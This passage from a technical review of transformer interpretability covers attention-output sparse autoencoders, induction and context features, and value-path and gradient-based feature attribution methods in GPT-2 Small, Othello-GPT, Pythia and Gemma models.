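| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 127 | 98% | 82% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 101 | 94% | 77% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 103 | 91% | 79% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 122 | 89% | 80% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 108 | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 100 | 88% | 84% |
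| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 23 | 85% | 85% |

On average, Ge and colleagues' SAEs have more active features per token (83 versus 16) and recover more of the loss (92% versus 85%), but their error terms still account for 8% to 31% of the variance.

The interpretability scores average 80% across the layers of GPT-2 Small, but each layer's score is based on only 30 features. The 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77% for layer 8, the worst, and from 83% to nearly 100% for layer 2, one of the best. Layers 2 and 8 probably do differ, but a gap like the one between layers 1 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

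Kissane and colleagues tested only one SAE on a model larger than GPT-2 Small, at layer 6 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B. It did worse than most of the GPT-2 SAEs, recovering 75% of the loss with 90 features active, and the raters could interpret 66% of the sampled features. The SAE had only 16,384 features, fewer than any of the GPT-2 SAEs, and was trained with a different loss, so it is hard to tell whether the model's size caused the worse results.

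As Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, loss recovered is also an awkward measure because it depends on how much deleting the layer harms the model. In Ge and colleagues' results, the layer 0 SAE recovers 99% of the loss and the layer 3 SAE only 87%, yet the model's loss is slightly higher with the layer 0 SAE (3.233 against 3.217). Presumably deleting layer 0 increases the loss so much that a similar error from the SAE is small by comparison.

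Good average scores don't guarantee that an SAE is adequate for a particular task. When Kissane and colleagues ran IOI prompts with their SAEs inserted one layer at a time, those for layers 1 to 6 roughly preserved the gap between the two names' logits. Those for layers 0, 7 and 8 shrank it noticeably, and those for layers 9 to 11 widened it while distorting the model's other predictions. The S-inhibition and name mover heads are all in layers 7 to 10, so the team could not trace the whole IOI circuit through features. They suggest that the late-layer SAEs may be inadequate because those layers need a separate feature for each name, and any one name is rare in the training text.

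### Induction features and context features

Many of the features describe how the current token relates to earlier text, as expected of layers that move information between tokens. Kissane and colleagues describe three families of features that they found in every model they studied. Induction features predict that a particular token will come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text. Local context features are active for a short stretch, such as a question that begins with "Which". High-level context features can stay active for most of a text, such as a text about pets.

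They examined one induction feature, from the two-layer model, in detail. It activates on a repeated token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text, as when "black" recurs after "blackboard". They tested two obvious alternatives to this description. If the feature responded to induction in general, it would be active throughout a repeated random sequence, but it was active only where "board" was the next token. If it responded to any confident prediction of "board", it would be active after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it was active there only when they added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence.

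Direct feature attribution traced 94% of the variance in the feature's activation to a single induction head. At high activations, "board" tokens earlier in the text accounted for more than 99.9%. Deleting the feature hurt the model mainly where "board" was the correct next token, and these cases made up 82% of the total increase in loss. These results largely match the standard account of induction, in which the head copies an earlier token.

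The same head had a share of at least 0.6 in 586 features. Kissane and colleagues tested whether each of these features activated where induction would predict its favoured token. Of the 586, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little to do with the head. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if models have an induction feature for every token, and perhaps other families of the same kind, a dictionary would have to be extremely large to include them all.

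The "Which" feature is less clear-cut, because three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance. This could be attention superposition, in which several heads share one behaviour. A dictionary for the whole layer can at least represent that shared behaviour as one feature.

### A survey of all 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues also used the decoder shares to study individual heads. For every head in GPT-2 Small, they looked for a common theme among the ten features in which it had the largest share. Heads in the first four layers mostly had features for single tokens and short phrases. Features in the middle layers were more abstract, covering things like justification, time and distance, and those in the last layer were mostly about grammar. They found many heads that earlier work had identified, including induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, and some new ones,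 such as a head in layer 8 that copies prepositions.

In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions, four had features in two clear groups, and the other 118 were more mixed. Based on those first 14 heads, the team estimated that at least 90% of heads have several unrelated roles.

They call this a lower bound, since a head with ten similar features might have a second role further down the list. But the estimate depends on how broadly one defines a role. Head 5.10, for example, has ten features that each track a context. The annotator counted it as having several roles because the contexts were unrelated, but it could equally be called a general "context" head. If the eight near misses count as single-role heads, the share with several roles falls to 85%. The survey also favours features that depend mainly on one head, so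 it provides little evidence about work that several heads share.

The team checked one head without using the SAEs. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits in sequences like "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and also helps complete the random-looking strings at the end of some web addresses. The team wrote test prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks. This is good evidence that 10.2 has at least two roles, though the team did not check the other heads in the same way.

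### Long-prefix and short-prefix induction

The survey also helped with the old question of why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of 5.1 tended to activate only when at least two tokens in a row had repeated, as in A B C … A B, where C should come next. This suggested that 5.1 specialises in long repeated prefixes, while 5.5 also responds to a single repeated token.

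Kissane and colleagues tested this by measuring attention directly. On random sequences with repeated stretches, they recorded each head's induction score, its average attention to the token that induction would copy. With a one-token prefix, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and head 5.5 scored about 0.7. With longer prefixes, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7.

They then took real passages with a long repeated prefix and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, so only one token still matched. Head 5.1's induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The heads therefore differ in what makes them attend. An earlier study of a two-layer model had found long-prefix behaviour in both of the model's induction heads, so this difference may not be universal.

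The SAE features helped suggest a hypothesis, but the evidence for it came from the attention patterns and changes to the text. The experiment doesn't identify the query and key features that make head 5.1 require a second match.

### Larger models and dead features

In August 2024, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, making the method available on a much larger scale. Like Kissane and colleagues, Lieberum and colleagues trained the attention SAEs on the joined head outputs before the output matrices. The release covers the attention, MLP and residual stream activations of every layer in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. The attention SAEs have about 16,000 or 65,000 features for the smaller model, and about 16,000 or 131,000 for the larger one. For the 27-billion-parameter model, Lieberum and colleagues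 trained only residual stream SAEs, on three layers.

They also measured how reconstruction error changes through a text. In a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the attention SAE's error rose steeply over the first few tokens and levelled off after about 100. The MLP SAE's error peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. They tentatively suggested that attention layers do more when they have more earlier text to draw on. If so, attention SAEs may look better in tests on short prompts than they would on long documents.

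Larger dictionaries often contain many dead features, which almost never activate. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that this problem is closely linked to the effective dimension of the activations. Attention outputs have an effective dimension of about 60% of the available space, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective dimension had more dead features. SAEs start training with random feature directions, many of which point largely outside the part of the space that attention uses. In a dictionary of one million features for an attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 87% were dead. Starting the features inside the active part of the space and using an optimiser suited to sparse activations brought this below 1%. The paper leaves open exactly how the low dimension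 causes features to die.

The output matrices cause much of this compression, so training an SAE on the joined head outputs, before those matrices are applied, may have a drawback. The SAE must reconstruct even the directions that the matrices will shrink, where errors have little effect on the rest of the model.

### What the features leave out

An attention-output SAE is trained only on the result of attention, not on the queries, keys or scores, so it can't break down the calculation that produced the attention pattern. Direct feature attribution can't either, because it takes the attention weights as given.

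The names of the features can hide this gap. A person chooses a label like "'board' is next by induction" after noticing that the feature is active on repeated text, so the label doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. The feature's activation shows that the repetition was detected upstream, and that detection happened in the query-key match. Kissane and colleagues list QK circuits among the parts of the transformer that their work leaves unexplained, although they did decompose one attention score into feature pairs in their IOI analysis.

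*Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic's interpretability team, described adding attention-output SAEs to attribution graphs. The graphs already used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers. Without attention-output features, an edge between features at different tokens combines every route through the attention heads in the layers between them. Attention-output features split that edge into steps, each at a particular layer and token and with examples that an analyst can look up.

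The team found this moderately useful, but "not as much as we expected". The new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. This makes sense for copying, where a "Sally" feature at one token and a "Sally" prediction at another already imply that a feature between them carries "Sally". The features didn't help explain how attention patterns form.

Jermyn and colleagues also point out that the heads that activate one of these features can change from prompt to prompt. The decoder shares of Kissane and colleagues can't reflect that variation, because they describe the SAE's weights, which are the same for every prompt. This hardly matters for the "board" feature, which comes almost entirely from one head, but it could matter a lot for a feature like "Which". The features also show only the token that receives the information, so finding its source takes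 a separate attribution step. Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred an alternative that learns the features at the source token together with the way attention moves them. It is less convenient to train because it needs whole texts, whereas an attention-output SAE can learn from one token position at a time.

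## Tracing features through value paths with attention held fixed, 2024

Direct feature attribution traces an attention feature back through one layer. Between February and June 2024, four papers chained these steps to trace features back through many layers, sometimes as far as the input tokens. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) did this in a small model trained on the board game Othello. The other three papers, by Ge and colleagues (an overlapping team), Dunefsky and colleagues, and Kissane and colleagues, used GPT-2 Small. All four methods treat the attention pattern as a constant, but they differ in how they handle MLP layers and choose which routes to follow.

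### One feature, one head

Take a target feature $t$ at token $i$, with encoder row $e_t$. Before the ReLU, its activation is $e_t^{\top} x_i$ plus a bias. Part of that comes from the outputs of earlier heads:

$$e_t^{\top} x_i = \dots + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^{(h)}_{ij}\; e_t^{\top} W^{(h)}_{OV}\, x_j + \dots$$

One of the terms in the source token's stream $x_j$ is $f_s d_s$, from the source feature. Keeping only that term gives the value-path edge through head $h$:

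$$c^{(h)}_{s \to t} = f_s \; A^{(h)}_{ij} \; \left(e_t^{\top} W^{(h)}_{OV}\, d_s\right)$$

All four methods also hold the layer normalisation scale constant, so it multiplies the result by one more recorded number. The SAEs of Kissane and colleagues take the head outputs as input before the output matrices are applied, so their version uses $W_V$ and the head's slice of the encoder row.

Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 4 at the first "Sally" of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, and the target is a "Sally comes next" feature at the second "Aunt". Two heads connect them. (The numbers are invented, and all other contributions are zero.)

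| | Source activation | Attention weight | OV weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Second head | 4 | 0.25 | −1 | −1.0 |

The target's activation is 6.2. If neither head's OV circuit carries the feature "previous token was Aunt" from the first "Sally" to the target, the formula gives that feature a contribution of zero, so removing it should leave the activation at 6.2. But the induction head was attending to "Sally" because of that feature. If removing it lowers the attention score for "Sally" by about 4.4, the head's attention falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and its contribution from 7.2 to 0.8. The total is then −0.2, so the ReLU sets the target's activation to zero.

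The formula gives the right answer in both cases when given the right attention weight, but it can't predict that weight's change from 0.9 to 0.1. The same problem affects features that do have a value path. Doubling the "Sally" feature doubles its contribution only if the feature doesn't affect where the heads attend.

### How the papers justify the constant

He et al. say they can treat the attention pattern as a constant because the model computes it independently of the OV circuit. The QK circuit, which computes the pattern, does have separate weights, but it reads the same residual stream as the OV circuit, so changing a feature can affect both at once. He et al. analyse attention scores in a separate step.

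Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge the problem more directly, pointing out that earlier components act through both circuits and can therefore have very nonlinear effects. They fix the pattern anyway, citing the practice that Elhage and colleagues introduced, and argue that knowing what a head moves is still very useful. They list the fixed pattern as a limitation and suggest approximating the softmax in future work. Kissane and colleagues also freeze the pattern.

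Ge and colleagues set the strictest standard for tracing features with attention held fixed. In an appendix, they consider functions that, like attention, multiply their input by a matrix that depends on that input. An analyst can always record the matrix and treat the rest as linear, but they call the resulting attribution "nothing but trivial" unless the analyst also explains where the matrix came from, or shows that it hardly varies or doesn't matter. By that standard, a value-path trace only partly explains a head, so their procedure also expands the important attention scores.

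### Getting past the MLP layers

An attention layer with a fixed pattern is linear, but a trace through several layers soon reaches an MLP, which is nonlinear. He et al. handle MLPs much as they handle attention. In common activation functions, a neuron's output is its input $z$ times a gate $\sigma(z)$. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. They fix every gate at its recorded value, which makes the MLP linear, so its output also divides into contributions from earlier features.

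Holding a neuron's gate fixed hides some effects, just as holding attention fixed does. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 5. The neuron is off, so its gate is 0 and neither feature gets any attribution. If the neuron would have suppressed the target, the method misses that the second feature helped the target by keeping the neuron off.

He and colleagues checked the approximation on 180 MLP features. For each feature, they compared the five most important sources according to their method with the five found by removing each source and rerunning the MLP. The average overlap (shared sources divided by all sources on either list) was 0.68, about the same as when two lists share four of their five sources. They ran no such check for attention, because the two methods should give the same answer when the attention pattern is fixed.

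Ge et al. and Dunefsky et al. replace the MLP layers with transcoders, so they have no gates to record, but the transcoders only approximate the MLP outputs. Ge et al.'s transcoders explain between 73% and 94% of the variance in those outputs. Dunefsky et al. report a case where the errors added up. On a short test prompt, a feature in layer 8 had an activation of 12.5 in the original model but only 4.9 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers.

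Kissane and colleagues trace connections between attention features, but they cannot trace a contribution from an MLP layer any further.

| | Model | Attention outputs | MLP layers | Choosing what to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Othello-GPT | SAE features | Gates held constant | Inspect the largest contributors |
| Ge and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | SAE features | Transcoders | Apply a threshold during the backward pass |
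| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Individual heads | Transcoders | Keep the strongest paths at each step |
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | SAE features | Dead ends | The user picks at each step |

### Recursive direct feature attribution

The method of Kissane and colleagues is the easiest to follow by hand. It uses their attention SAEs together with a second set of SAEs trained on the residual stream, and it works backwards from one feature on one prompt:

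1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some token.
2. Divide its activation among the source tokens, using the recorded attention weights, and pick a source token.
3. Divide that token's share among the residual-stream features there, plus an error term and a bias, and pick a feature.
4. Divide the activation of that feature among everything that wrote to the stream earlier: the token and position embeddings, each attention layer and each MLP layer.
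5. If an attention layer made a large contribution, divide its output into attention features.
6. Pick one of these, treat the source token as the new destination, and return to step 1.

In one of their examples, "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", they start from a layer 10 feature at the last token. The largest contribution to this feature, 0.52, comes from the token "is", with 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". At "is" they pick a residual-stream feature and find that layer 2 attention helped produce it. One of the features in that attention layer's output means roughly "the previous token was Dave". They conclude that the model routes information about Dave through "is" to the end of the sentence.

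The traced residual-stream feature accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.52 from "is", less than half as much as the error term (0.13). The largest contribution to that feature comes from the MLP in layer 5, where the trace has to stop. The example therefore shows one way information about Dave can reach the end, but it doesn't establish that most of it goes that way.

A second example needs only the first three steps. In "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", a layer 3 feature at "She" draws on features at "anda", the second token of "Amanda", including one for names ending in "anda" and one specifically for "Amanda". An attention pattern would show that a head attended to the name, but not what information about the name it retrieved.

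### Pulling a feature back through a head

Dunefsky and colleagues use the same formula in a different order. They start with the target's encoder row and carry it backwards through the head:

$$p = A_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{\top}\, e_t$$

The vector $p$ belongs at the source token. Its dot product with any component of the residual stream there gives that component's contribution to the target through the head, so the analyst can study $p$ like any other feature detector. To continue through a transcoder feature, the method replaces $p$ with that feature's encoder row, scaled by how strongly the feature's output direction matches $p$. It can then pull the result back through another head.

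Without $A_{ij}$, the remaining expression depends only on weights. An analyst can compare it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and list the tokens that would most strongly activate the target through this head. The list is valid for every prompt, provided the head attends to such a token.

Dunefsky and colleagues build a circuit with a greedy search. At each step they extend every current path by one feature or head, calculate the contributions, and keep the strongest few. They then merge the surviving paths into a graph, adding up the contributions of paths that share a node or an edge.

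### Hierarchical Attribution

Ge and colleagues treat the whole model as one graph, with attention fixed and transcoders in place of the MLPs. The attribution of a node $v$ to an output $t$ is its activation times the gradient of the output:

$$\text{attr}_{v,t} = a_v \,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

A single backward pass calculates this for every node. The usual method then deletes all nodes below a threshold, but this can leave nodes that no longer connect to anything. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an intermediate feature contributes 0.5 to the output, the sum of 3 from one earlier feature and −2.5 from another. The usual method deletes the intermediate feature but keeps the earlier feature with 3, even though its only route to the output is gone.

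Hierarchical Attribution deletes nodes during the backward pass. If the intermediate feature's attribution score of 0.5 is below the threshold, the method sets the gradient there to zero. The earlier feature, which had a score of 3, then drops out too because it can no longer receive credit through the intermediate one. On 20 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, with thresholds that produced circuits of many sizes, this consistently recovered more of the output logit than the usual method did with the same number of nodes.

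A theorem in the paper shows that, after pruning, the output the circuit accounts for (the recovered logit) equals the sum of the attributions of its starting points. Calculating it doesn't require deleting parts of the model and rerunning it, which avoids the problem of backup heads that take over when others are missing.

However, the attention pattern also stays the same no matter how much of the graph the procedure removes. A circuit could lose every feature that made the name movers attend to "Mary" and still score well, because the recorded attention weights would still move the information from "Mary". The score measures how well the circuit explains what the heads moved. Because the threshold is positive, the procedure also removes every node with a negative attribution, so the resulting circuits contain features that raise the output and omit those that lower it.

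### What the traces found

Othello-GPT is a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters that takes a list of moves and predicts legal next moves. Its features represent each piece as "mine" or "the opponent's" from the point of view of whoever has just moved, so a piece's label switches every turn.

He et al. traced a layer 2 attention feature that describes six squares of the board after White's move 8. Its three main sources were at moves 6, 7 and 8. Head 5 carried the information from White's moves, 6 and 8, and head 2 carried it from Black's move 7. For each source, the main head supplied between 105% and 113% of the contribution, and the other heads together contributed close to zero.

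Pieces that are "mine" at move 7 are "the opponent's" at move 8, so head 2 has to reverse the description while head 5 keeps it. He et al. suggest, from the attention patterns, that head 5 attends to a player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's. If so, getting the colours right depends on each head attending to the correct player's moves, which the value-path trace holds fixed and does not explain. The three sources account for only a small part of the feature's activation, though most of the remaining contributors had the same or a similar meaning.

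In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues studied a layer 1 attention feature that is active inside square brackets. On a test string with nested brackets, its main source was a feature for the opening bracket, and on average 84% of that contribution came through head 1.1. A closing-bracket feature switches the attention feature off through the same head. Just after an inner bracket had closed, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the attention feature's final activation, and negative contributions cancelled most of it. Ge and colleagues found this by inspecting contributions directly, whereas Hierarchical Attribution would have discarded the closing bracket.

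Tokens just after an opening bracket attend to it strongly, and later tokens attend to it less and less, so the bracket contributes less to the feature as the text goes on. This decline comes entirely from the attention weight $A_{ij}$, because the source activation and the OV weight stay the same.

Ge and colleagues' induction example is a sentence that contains "in WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a feature that predicts single capital letters is active. An "M" feature at the earlier "M" supplies 35% of its activation, and seven related features supply another 33%, mostly through head 5.1. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that head 5.1 responds more strongly to repeats of at least two tokens, since "in Web" occurs both times. The value paths explain how "M" gets copied, but Ge and colleagues had to analyze the attention score to find out why head 5.1 attended to the earlier "M".

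Dunefsky and colleagues looked at prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 37. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this, and they traced back from that layer through head 9.1. They then took the layer 10 features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts and looked for the layer 0 features with the strongest connections to them through 9.1. These mostly respond to two-digit numbers, even when the ranking uses weights alone. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The result is good evidence about what head 9.1 moves, but it doesn't show how the head finds the year.

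They also tried to work out what features do from circuits alone, without seeing the text. This worked well for a feature that responds to the word "all", which got nearly all its input from the current token. It was less successful for a feature that drew on many earlier tokens through many heads. They guessed that this feature responds to phrases like "with a total estimated", which fitted many of the strongest examples but few of the weakest. They report that features pulled back through attention tended to be harder to interpret.

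On IOI, Ge and colleagues compared "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version that swaps the first two names. The two circuits pass through largely the same heads, which agree well with those Wang and colleagues had identified, but they use different features. When "Mary" comes after "and", the model uses a feature for the second of two linked names, and when "Mary" comes first, it uses a feature for a person likely to be the main topic.

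Kissane and colleagues found related features by deleting features one at a time. Three layer 5 features had a clear effect at the second "John", and all three depend on whether the first "John" came before or after "and". This suggested what the position signal in IOI consists of, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. To test it, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra filler text but kept the order of the repeated name and "and". The model retained 93% of the gap between the two names' logits, on a scale where deleting the outputs counts as zero. Replacing only "and" with "alongside" left 43%, and five other replacements left between 29% and 68%.

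A value-path trace can follow these features only as far as the S-inhibition heads. The next step runs through the name movers' queries, so both teams had to decompose attention scores to study it.

### Paths through several heads

Information can pass through more than one head on its way from source to target. If a head in one layer moves it from token $j$ to token $k$, and a head in a later layer moves it from $k$ to $i$, the contribution is

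$$f_s \; A^{(2)}_{ik}\, A^{(1)}_{kj} \; \left(e_t^{\top} W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}\, d_s\right)$$

with the numbers marking the first and second head. This path has two attention weights that the trace does not explain, and a path through three heads has three.

The number of such paths grows exponentially with the number of attention layers between the two features. In each layer, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, which makes 13 options per layer and $13^n$ paths through $n$ layers. Two layers give 169 paths, and the eleven attention layers between the first MLP and the last give about 1.8 trillion.

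The number of paths grows with the distance between the source and target tokens. If they are ten tokens apart, two attention layers with 12 heads each offer 24 paths through a single head. A path can also use one head from each layer, and each of these 144 pairs can connect at any of the 11 token positions from source to target, which adds 1,584 paths.

One backward pass adds up all the paths between two features without listing them, so the total is easy to calculate but much harder to break down by head. An edge of 6 could come from one head contributing all of it, three heads contributing 2 each, or one contributing 10 and another −4. Each head has its own query and key weights, so an analyst who wants to know why the information moved must first know which head moved it.

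Three of the four methods limit the problem by placing features at the output of every attention layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, and at most 12 heads share it in GPT-2 Small. This let He and colleagues see that two heads in layer 0 of Othello-GPT jointly activate one feature, a small case of attention superposition, while two related features depend on only one of those heads.

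Dunefsky and colleagues have no attention features, so they keep the heads as nodes and rely on the greedy search. For a layer 8 feature at the 38th token, the first step back through attention alone has about 4,100 options (108 heads times 38 tokens). The search keeps only the strongest, so it can miss a large effect made up of many weak paths. Keeping the heads does preserve information that would be lost by summing the paths into one edge per pair of features, as in the later attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. For example, one of their layer 8 features responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", partly because of features for years. The year information arrived through head 5.6 on one prompt and through head 2.9 on another.

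## Gradient methods that let the attention pattern change, 2024

A value-path trace gives the feature "previous token was Aunt" no credit for the prediction "Sally", because that feature only affects where the induction head attends. The main alternative in 2024 was to change a feature, let everything after it change in response, including attention, and measure the effect on the output. Doing this for every feature takes too long, so researchers estimated the effects with gradients. Marks and colleagues built whole feature circuits this way in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

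### Activation patching and two approximations

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The model runs on both, then runs on the first again with one activation $a$ swapped for its value from the second. The result is the activation's indirect effect on some measure $m$ of the output:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

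Here $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". All later layers recompute their outputs, so if the new value changes where a head attends, the effect includes that change.

Each activation needs its own run. *AtP*, the paper by Kramár and colleagues, gives a count of 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of the output:

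$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m \big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation at once. But it assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the patched value. Integrated gradients averages the slope at $N$ points along the way:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m \big|_{\frac{k}{N} a_{\text{clean}} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) a_{\text{patch}}} \right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

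Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$. This is slower, partly because one pass can't handle two activations when one depends on the other. The amount of computation therefore also grows with the model's depth.

In the previous section's invented example, removing the "previous token was Aunt" feature lowered the induction head's contribution from 7.2 to 0.8, a true drop of 6.4. The estimated drop is 0 with attention held fixed, 3.2 with a single gradient, and 6.4 with integrated gradients using ten points.

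### Building a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M's token embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. The attention SAEs had between 127 and 215 features active per token and explained 83% to 92% of the variance. For Gemma-2-2B, they used the Gemma Scope SAEs.

They insert each SAE into the running model by rewriting the activation as its features plus the error term. The sum equals the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change, but each feature now has its own gradient. The error term depends on the reconstruction, so any change in a feature would cause an equal and opposite change in the error, and the gradient would be zero. To prevent this, they block gradients through the error term. They also pass the gradient straight back to the original activation so that earlier features still receive it.

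The nodes are features and error terms whose average effect, positive or negative, is larger in size than a threshold. Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching with real patching on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was usually accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there, so the team used them to score nodes.

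An edge from node $u$ to a later node $d$ has the weight

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_{u,\,\text{stop}(M)}\, d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

where $M$ is the set of nodes between $u$ and $d$, which the calculation treats as constants. The weight estimates how much changing $u$ would alter the output through its direct influence on $d$. This formula uses gradients only at the clean values, so saturation can distort edges more than nodes.

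### What an edge into an attention feature contains

Marks and colleagues do not mention freezing attention. They describe blocking gradients only through error terms and through nodes between the two ends of an edge. Queries, keys and attention weights are not nodes in their graph, so gradients should pass through the softmax as usual.

Take a residual-stream feature $s$ at token $j$ and an active attention feature $t$ at a later token $i$. Ignoring layer normalisation, one head contributes this much to the gradient of $t$ with respect to $s$:

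$$\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial f_s} = A_{ij}\, e_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_s \;+\; A_{ij}\, (q_i^{\top} W_K\, d_s) \Big( u_j - \sum_{k \le i} A_{ik}\, u_k \Big)$$

Here $u_k = e_t^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_k$ is what $t$ would receive from token $k$ if the head gave that token all its attention. The first term is the value path, as in the frozen methods. The second is the effect on attention, which is large when $s$ strongly raises the score of token $j$ and that token would contribute much more to $t$ than the head's current average. If $s$ is at token $i$, it can also change the query, which adds another term.

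The edge adds these terms together across all heads in the layer. A feature that carries the information "Sally" and a feature that makes the head attend to "Sally" could therefore have identical edges. The second term also contains the whole query vector $q_i$, not broken down into features. A circuit might contain edges from "Aunt" at the final token and from "previous token was Aunt" at "Sally" to the same attention feature, but it would not show that the two only work as a pair.

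For prompts built from a template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two token positions as two nodes, so an edge shows which position information came from and which it went to. For varied text, they add up the effects over all positions, so each feature appears only once and an edge into an attention feature doesn't show which token attended to which.

### Results on subject-verb agreement

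The main test was choosing the right verb form after four kinds of phrase, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. To measure faithfulness, Marks and colleagues set every node outside a circuit $C$ to its average value and compared the result with the full model $M$ and the empty circuit:

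$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-circuit nodes needed for most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed for half the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit they examined for "The athlete that the managers like" sentences | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

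The circuits small enough to label by hand recovered only about a fifth of the performance. The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to specific words, which differed between the discovery and test sentences.

Error terms make the comparison with neurons uneven, because each counts as one node but is a whole vector. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in the error term, which can make a circuit look smaller than it is. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The advantage over neurons may also depend on the method, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neuron circuits can be small too.

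Marks and colleagues also tested completeness by removing only the circuit. Removing a few feature nodes was enough to eliminate the model's performance on the task, but the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

In the circuit for "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. A second pathway moves this information to the end of the clause with the help of features that detect clause boundaries. These boundary features could carry the information themselves or change where a head attends, and the edges don't show which.

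The method also works without matched prompts, by estimating the effect of setting each feature to zero. Marks and colleagues used this version to produce circuits for thousands of automatically discovered behaviours in Pythia-70M. In one circuit, which continues numbered sequences, some features recognise patterns like "A3 … A" and copy the "3", while others move on to the next number. As with Kissane and colleagues' "board" feature, the circuit doesn't show how the model matched the two "A"s.

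*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) later applied the approach to garden-path sentences, which initially suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Its circuits in the same two models contained 65 to 182 interpretable features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) still uses attribution patching to score SAE features on IOI.

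### The query-key correction

To keep a saturated softmax from hiding important queries and keys, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly. For a query at token $i$, their estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{QK}}(q_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \left( A_{ij}^{\text{patch}} - A_{ij} \right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

where $A_{ij}^{\text{patch}}$ comes from combining the patched query with the clean keys. A key can affect every later token that attends to it, so its estimate adds up the changes for all those queries. Recomputing the whole softmax for each key would be slow, but changing one key leaves the relative weights of the other tokens unchanged. Using this shortcut, the corrections for all queries and keys together cost less than two forward passes.

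To test the correction, Kramár and colleagues patched every query, key, value and head output in Pythia-12B and compared the true ranking of effects with the estimated one. On a prompt pair asking for the country of Barcelona or Beijing, the correction greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys with low estimated ranks and accounted for most of the total improvement. It also helped on 120 IOI prompt pairs. They present the benefit mainly in plots of rankings and of the number of runs needed to find the most important nodes.

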